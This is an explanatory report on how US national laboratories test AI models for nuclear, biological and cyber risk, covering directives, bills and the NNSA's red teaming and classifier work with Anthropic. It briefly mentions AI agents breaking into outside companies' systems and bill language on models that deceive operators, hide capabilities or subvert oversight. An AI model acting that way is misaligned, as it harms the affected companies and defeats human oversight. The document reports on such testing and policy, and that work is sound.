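# Government National Laboratories in AI Safety and Interpretability Research

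## What national laboratories are and why they test AI

A national laboratory is a large research institution that a government owns or mainly funds to carry out a lasting public mission. The US Department of Energy oversees 17 of them. The oldest date back to the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and together the laboratories now cover nuclear weapons, particle physics, energy, materials, biology and computing. Since 2024, several have also tested advanced AI models, chiefly to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack critical systems such as the power grid. Some of their researchers study how the models work inside. The laboratories do this work partly because of their unusual legal form and partly because of a 1954 law on nuclear secrets.

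### Government property, run by contractors

At nearly every laboratory, the government owns the facilities and a contractor employs the people. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, for example, and Princeton University runs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos; it is a partnership between the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a research non-profit. The Department of Energy's *2024 Corporate Overview* (2024) calls this arrangement, which dates from the Manhattan Project, the bomb programme of the Second World War, an important reason for the laboratories' continued vitality. The exception in the laboratory directors' listing, NLDC (2021), is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government operates itself.

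The other 16 are federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), of which there are 41 across the government. Gallo (2026) sets out the terms in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a survey for Congress. An FFRDC exists to meet a long-term research need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. It gets deeper access to government and supplier data than an ordinary contractor, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, it must work objectively and independently, stay free of conflicts of interest, disclose its activities fully to the agency that sponsors it, and never use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Contracts run for up to five years, but the sponsor can keep renewing them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since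 1964.

These terms work fairly well for testing somebody else's AI model. A developer can share an unreleased model with less fear that the tester will become a competitor, and the tester does not depend on the developer for funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this case for centres under the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work and so leave them with no stake in how a company's model performs. The argument is somewhat weaker for the Energy Department's laboratories, which are also customers and partners of AI companies, since a laboratory that relies on a company's models for its own research has some stake in that company. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on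 U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The laboratories' management record is also mixed. In 2004, the mishandling of classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student closed Los Alamos for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. Gallo adds that Congress's auditors still list the major contracts and projects of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, as at high risk of waste and mismanagement. To limit distraction, the department requires an in-depth review before approving more outside work at a science laboratory once its work for other agencies and private parties passes a threshold tied to its operating budget. AI testing for the Commerce Department or a company would count as outside work.

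### Weapons laboratories and science laboratories

The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the US nuclear stockpile and answer to the NNSA. In the 2024 fiscal year, Sandia spent $4.6 billion in federal research money, Los Alamos $3.9 billion and Livermore $2.2 billion. Together, according to Gallo's figures, they accounted for half of the spending by all 16 contractor-run laboratories. Part of this money pays for some of the world's largest supercomputers, which the laboratories use to simulate nuclear reactions, the ageing of materials and the effects of weapons. CSIS considers the scale of these simulations unmatched elsewhere.

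Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois are science laboratories under the department's Office of Science, and their work is mostly open. They host user facilities, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*, researchers funded by other agencies or private companies can also use these facilities. The laboratories vary greatly in size. Oak Ridge spent $2.1 billion in federal research money in 2024, while Ames Laboratory in Iowa spent $39 million.

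The two groups' work overlaps more than their names suggest. Oak Ridge began as part of the bomb project, and several laboratories outside the weapons group do secret work. When the government formed its TRAINS Taskforce for national security testing of AI in November 2024, ten laboratories joined, and only three were weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names Brookhaven, Idaho and Savannah River among the other seven. The relevant expert on biology, chemistry or the power grid may well work outside the weapons laboratories.

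### Restricted Data

The law treats nuclear weapons knowledge unlike any other secret. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a booklet for officials who might come across such material, attributes this to Congress's view that nuclear weapons were so uniquely destructive that slowing their spread required firm government control over everything to do with making them.

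The result was a legal category called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; or the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government formally removes it.

An ordinary secret is classified when an official decides that it needs protection, under rules the president sets by executive order, but Restricted Data needs no such decision. The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* explains that the definition begins with "all data", so it is commonly read to mean that nuclear weapons information is "born classified", even if nobody in the government created it. The Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters (2020) states that Restricted Data is never automatically declassified,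 no matter how old it is, and that only the Energy Department may declassify it.

Access requires a clearance that covers this category. The Energy Department issues its own clearances, the best known of which is the Q clearance. Q clearance holders need a further authorisation for "Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information" to see much of the top secret material, according to the article *Q clearance*.

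Nobody wrote these rules with AI in mind, and they apply to it awkwardly. If information can be born classified in a private citizen's notebook, it can presumably also be born classified in a chatbot's reply, when a model trained only on public physics derives a correct detail of weapon design.

### What a company cannot test alone

A tester without a security clearance cannot recognise the most dangerous answers a model might give about building a weapon, which are those that are both correct and secret. If the model confidently gives a figure for a difficult step, a wrong figure is no help to a weapon builder, and a correct one that is in every textbook adds little. The tester can search the open literature to check whether the figure is public, but cannot confirm a secret figure that way. The tester may not even know which questions to ask, because the list of steps at which real weapons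 programmes stalled is itself sensitive. A company cannot solve this problem by hiring one physicist with a clearance, because the physicist could not discuss the answers with uncleared colleagues or type them into the company's test software.

OpenAI described this limit in its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the safety document it published for that model in February 2025. The company had run two nuclear evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. One had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, and the other had 87 harder questions that called for expert and hands-on knowledge. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote both sets. OpenAI's best-scoring system, a research tool it had released shortly before, got 77% on the first and 74% on the second. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological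 weapon. But it added that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, that this limited its view of certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise wrote in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* that the sensitivity of weapons information makes these risks hard to evaluate for "a private company acting alone", and gave this as its reason for turning to the NNSA in April 2024. The NNSA used red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to draw harmful output or behaviour from a model. Its staff probed Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, to see whether people could misuse it to develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive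 nuke info* (2024). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Claude 3 Sonnet counted as one in 2024, though much stronger models now exist.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, objects that a language model is limited by its training data, so Claude cannot reveal nuclear secrets it was not trained on. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Khlaaf dismisses the company's promise that Claude will not help build a bomb as "security theater". This is a good argument against the fear that a model will recite a classified document. It is weaker against the possibility that a model might combine public facts into something that is not public, as an able physicist without a clearance would, and models' ability to reason has grown a great deal since 2024. Only people with clearances can check whether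 any model has done this.

Physical obstacles also limit the risk, regardless of what AI can do. OpenAI pointed out that a would-be bomb maker still needs fissile material and a plant to process it, both of which are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide.

### What the laboratories have that others lack

The laboratories' clearest advantage is their classified expertise, which nobody outside government can replace when it comes to nuclear weapons. They also have experimental facilities, large computers and thousands of working scientists, though other organizations have these too, to a lesser degree.

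Facilities matter most for measuring uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and lists such a trial only at Anthropic, which had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. (OpenAI also uses "uplift" for a rise in test scores from one model to the next, which involves no human participants.) This kind of trial produces only a written plan. Testing whether people can carry out the work requires a laboratory with benches and safety officers. Testing attacks on electrical equipment also requires physical facilities.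 The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists testbeds, controlled environments in which developers can try out AI safely, among the department's contributions to AI security, alongside adversarial testing against weapons threats and against cyberattacks on the grid.

Interpretability research uses both the laboratories' computing and their researchers to try to explain a model's outputs by examining its internal computations. For example, a researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a text concerns uranium enrichment, even when the model's reply never mentions it. The laboratories' scientists are also useful as participants in trials of models. At an event for 1,000 of them, Anthropic had researchers try Claude on problems from their own fields, with tasks ranging from literature search to planning experiments. Such a trial measures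 how useful a model is to science. It provides little direct evidence about danger, though planning a harmful experiment takes much the same ability as planning a beneficial one.

The laboratories are separate from the government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The centre chairs the TRAINS Taskforce and coordinates tests, but relies on the laboratories' knowledge for nuclear questions. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Ames, the smallest of the contractor-run laboratories, spends nearly four times as much, though almost none of it goes to testing AI. The companies build the models, control access to them and decide when to release them, so a laboratory can tell a company that its model contains too much information about warheads, but the company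 has to fix it.

### From 2023 to late 2026

The Biden administration founded the Commerce Department's centre in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The NNSA and the laboratories began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, and the TRAINS Taskforce followed that November. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, in its AI Action Plan, urged the laboratories to work with AI companies. That November it launched the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. Rozen (2026) reported on 3 August, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that the administration had settled the details of voluntary cyber tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their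 AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. According to ABC News, CAISSI had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research.

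The public record of the laboratories' own work is uneven, and some parts are more reliable than others. An executive order shows that the government assigned a task, but not that anyone carried it out. Red teaming by weapons designers may be the most thorough test that any model faces, but outsiders learn of it mainly through short statements by the agency and the company involved. A published experiment with a control group can support an estimate of uplift, at least for the participants and the model tested. Results from a grid testbed hold for the testbed itself, but only probably for the real grid. Budgets and staff numbers indicate a laboratory's capacity, which may be much greater than the work it has done.

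## What orders, agreements and bills assign to the laboratories

No federal law requires an AI company to let a national laboratory test its models. The laboratories' role in AI safety depends on presidential directives, which the next president can revoke, and on agreements that departments and companies can leave. President Biden issued their fullest instructions in October 2024. President Trump rescinded them in June 2026 and issued no public replacement for the instructions on testing models for nuclear risks. Most bills in Congress on AI testing would assign the work to the Commerce Department. The one bill that would require the Energy Department to test every leading model has not passed.

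### Biden's directives

Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to work with the Energy Department on making testbeds available to AI developers. It also required the Energy Department to fund a research network on privacy technology. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

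The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Commerce, completed in August 2024, divides the testing of AI models between the two departments. Energy leads classified and unclassified evaluations of nuclear and radiological threats, both before and after a model's release. Commerce leads unclassified evaluations of other threats, including hacking and loss of control. For chemical and biological threats, Commerce leads the unclassified work and Energy runs its own tests, some of them classified. Commerce also negotiates with companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments. Energy can brief Commerce staff on classified results if they hold clearances and need to know.

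So the laboratories would normally get a company's model through Commerce, though the memorandum lets each department make its own arrangements. The NNSA had already made one with Anthropic that April.

The memorandum creates no binding obligations, transfers no money and leaves each department to pay its own costs. Energy promised only its "best effort" to find time on its supercomputers for Commerce. The revocation of Order 14110 did not end the memorandum, because the departments signed it under standing statutes. It runs to August 2029, but either department can leave on 30 days' notice.

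The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25, turned these intentions into instructions with deadlines. It made the Commerce Department's centre the companies' main contact and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release. It reserved nuclear risk for the Energy Department.

The department, acting through the NNSA, had 120 days to try to build the capability to test AI models for nuclear risks quickly and systematically. This required computers that could run classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data. It also required automated evaluations that staff would keep up to date, an interface for human red teaming, and the technical and legal means to move models into the testing facilities quickly. The models could come from the government or a company,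 or be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters.

The department then had to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days after the NNSA received it. Testers had to try the model largely as received and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that might bring out abilities the original did not show. The 30-day limit was probably the most useful provision for developers, since a company about to release a model will seldom wait months for results.

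At least once a year, the department had to send the president an assessment that summarised each evaluation, recommended any corrections and judged whether the test methods were adequate. The recommendations had to cover steps to prevent disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The drafters evidently thought a model might produce information the law treats as secret. They also directed the Energy and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies to consider AI when declassifying documents, because AI systems had extracted information from redacted and anonymised data.

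The instructions on chemical and biological weapons were more tentative. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce centre had 210 days to plan future classified evaluations, including safeguards against anyone mistaking a test for the development of an offensive weapon. Energy had 270 days to start a pilot project with the experts and facilities for classified tests. Biden also directed eight agencies, including Energy, to prioritise research on AI safety, but set no deadline. He gave interpretability as one example of what they might study.

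All the testing deadlines fell after Trump took office. The nuclear testing capability was due in February 2025, and the first annual assessment and the chemical and biological pilot were due in July. NSM-25 was still formally in force, because Trump had revoked Order 14110 but not the memorandum. The assessments were for the president, so the public has no routine way to learn whether the department met these dates.

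### The TRAINS Taskforce

The government formed the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024, four weeks after the memorandum, to put its approach into practice across agencies. The Commerce centre, now called CAISSI, chairs it. The founding members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the National Institutes of Health.

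Members lend the taskforce experts and technical facilities. Together they develop evaluation methods, assess risks and carry out red teaming on subjects from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to an update to NIST's announcement of the taskforce. The announcement mentions no separate budget and no power to demand a model. Membership therefore shows that a laboratory's experts are available, but not how many models they have tested or how much time they spend on the work.

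### What Trump changed

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, made the Commerce centre the lead evaluator of national security risks in frontier models, working with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Energy Department is one such agency, and the plan names it directly in two related recommendations: developing the science of measuring AI models, alongside NIST and the National Science Foundation, and investing in testbeds.

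On interpretability, the plan recommended a research programme under DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, with the Commerce centre and the National Science Foundation as partners. It did not name Energy as a partner in that programme, but included it in a smaller effort, a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. Unlike Biden's memorandum, the plan set no binding deadlines for the laboratories, because it only recommended actions.

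On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced that memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called NSM-25 outdated and criticized its "ideological mandates". The complaint concerned how the government adopts AI for its own use, but nuclear testing of commercial models seems to have been dropped along with the rest of the memorandum.

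The new memorandum is mainly about getting the best commercial models into the hands of soldiers and intelligence officers. It gives the energy secretary several tasks, most of which are shared with the defence secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies:

- Within 90 days, help the White House draw up a plan for secure computing facilities, including an "AI test range" for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.
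- Within 120 days, form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology. These may include joint red-teaming exercises, the vetting of staff and security research that companies cannot do alone.
- Within 120 days, start exchanges of data and models among national security agencies, and help write baseline security practices for their AI systems.
- Develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission.

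The joint red-teaming exercises come closest to the laboratories' earlier role, but their stated purpose is different. Under Biden's memorandum, testers were to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The 2026 partnerships are meant to help secure models against threats such as theft and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. A joint exercise could cover both purposes if the company and the department agreed.

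The published text directs the Defense Department, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence to write standard test methods for national security AI. It doesn't mention nuclear risk or the national laboratories, and it sets no 30-day limit for an evaluation. It also directs agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Steerability" here means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour, so a laboratory would have some basis for proposing interpretability research.

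A classified annex was due by early September 2026 and may assign responsibility for testing AI models for nuclear risk. Even if it does not, the Energy Department keeps its authority over Restricted Data, because that authority comes from the Atomic Energy Act and no president can cancel it by memorandum. The department can still test models for nuclear risk, and its agreement with Commerce still gives it the lead. It no longer has a public instruction to do the testing quickly and report the results every year.

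### CAISSI's agreements with companies

Most models reach government testers through CAISI. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the new agreements as building on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to fit the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directions.

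Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can learn very little about how much chemistry a model knows if it refuses to discuss nerve agents, and someone may later find a new way around the refusal. With the safeguards off, testers can measure the underlying ability. They need separate tests of the released version to learn whether its safeguards work.

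The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Apart from the NNSA's direct work with companies, this is now the main documented way a laboratory scientist might examine an unreleased commercial model.

By May 2026 the centre, a small office, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. This total does not show how many evaluations covered nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, how many involved laboratory staff, or how often a company changed a model as a result. Companies participate voluntarily, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the results.

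CAISI's position has since weakened. Its $10 million budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, now also serves as acting director. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

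Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure on the centre's findings, while others hope it will gain more prominence and perhaps more money. The laboratories rely on the centre to chair the taskforce and negotiate access to models, so a vacancy in its leadership or a change in its reporting line can delay their work.

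### Executive Order 14409 and the cyber tests

The administration's main testing initiative in 2026 was about hacking. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, three days before he rescinded Biden's memorandum. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security Departments 60 days to set up a process in consultation with NIST and several White House officials.

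The process starts with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a given model has crossed that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

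A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This limited release may come well before the public one. The developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners together, so that defenders have time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

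Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or clearance for new models. But the administration can apply pressure in other ways, and by July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service sees gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to identify the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems creates a target for attackers. The order provides no new money.

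The order never mentions the Energy Department or its laboratories. They could still take part under a phrase that allows coordination "with other agencies, as appropriate", or through the TRAINS Taskforce. The omission is odd because the order names local utilities among those that should get better defensive tools, and the Energy Department has testbeds and specialists for attacks on the power grid.

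Under the 2026 order, a model's status depends only on its hacking ability, so a model that gave excellent help with a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered. Biden's memorandum had given the NSA 120 days to develop classified tests for cyber risks, and the NNSA the same time to develop them for nuclear risks. The 2026 order renewed the NSA's task and gave it more weight, but the NNSA's task has no public successor.

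The administration finished the framework for these tests at the start of August. A White House official gave Rozen of Reuters no details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued the administration under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since developers could train models to pass them, but that reason does not apply to the list of agencies involved, which would at least show whether the laboratories have a role.

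### Two bills for the Energy Department

Two Senate bills would have given the Energy Department a much larger role. Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the first, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), in July 2024. The introduced version would have authorised $2.4 billion a year, 240 times CAISSI's current budget, for five years. Most of the activities it listed involved building and using AI for science, energy and security. National laboratories would have competed to host at least eight AI research centres, each with at least $30 million a year, and the department would have had to hire and train at least 500 researchers.

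The bill also included a programme to evaluate and reduce AI risks. The department would have had to classify these risks, starting from a list that included a model's ability to generate classified information, help produce nuclear weapons information, write malware, deceive its operator and act on its own against human intentions. The last two concern a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge and would have taken the laboratories well beyond their traditional expertise. The programme would not have required companies to submit their models. A Senate committee replaced the original text before sending the bill to the full chamber in November 2024, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

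Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would set up a programme in the Energy Department to track risks to national security, civil liberties and labour protections, the news site FedScoop reported. It would cover systems whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a common way to single out the largest models. Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation, sets out the main duties:

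- Developers must take part in the programme and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data, weights (the trained parameters) and details of its design.
- Nobody may deploy a covered system commercially without meeting these requirements. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day.
- The department must start the programme within 90 days of the bill's becoming law. It must offer classified testing, red teaming that matches sophisticated attempts to defeat safeguards and, where feasible, assessments by independent outsiders.
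- Within 360 days, the energy secretary must recommend to Congress how the government should oversee advanced AI. The options the programme studies may include nationalisation.

The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The demand for weights and training data matters for interpretability because researchers cannot examine a model's internal computations through a chat window. NIST's description of CAISI's agreements mentions models with their safeguards removed, but not the transfer of weights.

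The bill is less strict than its fines suggest. According to Congress Docket's summary, the ban on deployment applies to developers that refuse to take part or withhold information, not to those whose models perform badly in the tests. The government would get a lot of evidence about dangerous models, but would need another law to stop their deployment. The summary also doesn't specify which laboratories would do the work. The choice is fairly obvious for nuclear questions, but no laboratory has an established lead in testing for "scheming", which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving people by hiding its capabilities or subverting oversight.

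### The proposals of 2026

The proposals of 2026 mostly favour the Commerce Department. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to give the testing centre a permanent basis in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to provide the money. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The bill would help the laboratories indirectly, by making the centre, which chairs the taskforce, harder to abolish.

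After AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in July, senators discussed stronger duties for developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September they were considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

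Three larger proposals were before Congress by early December. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The bills take different approaches. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version concentrated on disclosure, with a public register of frontier developers and a 72-hour limit for reporting serious incidents, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most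 of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Any of these regulators would face the problem that Commerce faces now. They could order a test for nuclear risk, but their staff could not judge the most sensitive answers without help from the Energy Department. A compulsory system run from Commerce would therefore probably increase demand for the weapons laboratories' experts, who may not have time because their main job is the nuclear stockpile.

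*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy paper from November 2026, would give the laboratories a more direct role. It names no author, so its political support is hard to judge. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. A team of federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, much as examiners do at large banks.

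The paper takes its scale from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and from the biosafety levels that public health officials use for laboratories. The nuclear comparison suits the laboratories' experience, but AI hazards are harder to classify. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Nobody has an equivalent measure for AI. The amount of computing used in training is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, because newer methods get more ability from the same computing. The laboratories and their partners would have to base the levels on tests of what models can do and revise those tests as models improved.

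The table gives the position in December 2026. "Mandatory" refers to duties on AI companies.

| Text | Status | Lead agency | Role for the laboratories | Testing mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | Several, including Commerce and Energy | Testbeds, through the Energy Department | No |
| Energy–Commerce memorandum (2024) | Term runs to August 2029; not binding | Energy for nuclear and radiological threats; Commerce for other unclassified tests | Nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological evaluations | No |
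| NSM-25 (October 2024) | Rescinded June 2026 | Commerce; Energy for nuclear risk | Fast nuclear testing through the NNSA; chemical and biological pilot | No |
| TRAINS Taskforce (November 2024) | Active | Commerce | Ten laboratories are members | No |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Current policy; recommendations only | Commerce for security evaluations; DARPA for interpretability | Measurement science and testbeds, through the Energy Department | No |
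| CAISSI's agreements with five developers | Active | Commerce | Experts can join tests through the taskforce | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | In force | Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security; the NSA director designates models | None named | No |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | In force | Defense and intelligence agencies | None named; the energy secretary has tasks on security, computing and the Genesis Mission | No |
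| Department of Energy AI Act (2024), as introduced | Lapsed | Energy | At least eight AI centres | No |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (2025) | Not passed | Energy | Likely testers, but the summary names none | Yes |
| House bill on the testing centre (2026) | Passed committee in June | Commerce | None reported | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Proposed | New Commerce regulator | Unclear | Sets up evaluations; no binding safety standards |
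| MONITOR Act (2026) | Proposed | New Commerce regulator | Unclear | Yes, approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Discussion draft | New Commerce regulator | Unclear | Yes, with evaluators inside companies |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) | Unsigned proposal | Several agencies jointly | Help to set hazard levels | Yes, with federal examiners inside companies |

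## Secret testing by nuclear weapons experts

In the Energy Department's best-known test of a company's AI, the NNSA began red teaming Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024 by agreement with the company. This was six months before Biden's memorandum, and the president had not instructed the agency to do it. After about a year, the NNSA and Anthropic turned to building a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as harmless or concerning. The red teaming results are secret, but Anthropic published test figures for the classifier. Those figures support a weaker conclusion than the headline number of 96% accuracy suggests.

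### A model in a top secret environment

Weapons experts can't test a chatbot over the internet, as most testers do, if their questions would reveal secrets, because the text would end up on a company's computers. The NNSA and Anthropic therefore brought Claude into a top secret environment, where NNSA staff could question it using everything they knew. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud-computing company.

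Axios reported that the pilot began with Claude 3 Sonnet and ran through February 2025, which gave the NNSA time to test the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Wendin Smith, who spoke for the agency, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. The worry was presumably a terrorist group or a state without nuclear weapons, since the established nuclear powers would learn little from a chatbot.

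Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings because they were sensitive, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. Neither the Axios report nor Anthropic's later account specifies how many experts took part, how long they spent, whether they had a version of Claude without its safeguards, or whether Claude ever gave an answer that was both correct and secret.

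Secrecy also limits what the company can learn. If a reply contained Restricted Data, the company's engineers would have to fix the fault without being allowed to see it.

A result from early 2025 is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations, but did not name the models being evaluated.

### From red teaming to a classifier

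The NNSA's staff drew on a year of red teaming to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff, so it was presumably controlled but not classified. This was probably the most important decision in the project, because a more detailed list might have caught more, but the people who had to turn it into software could not have read it.

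Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams built the classifier from the list. The classifier, which Anthropic compares to a spam filter, labels each conversation as concerning or harmless in real time.

The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. The NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test cases, some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. They used more than 300 prompts in total, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

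Anthropic thanks the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories, but doesn't name the laboratories or describe what they did. The weapons laboratories are the most likely candidates.

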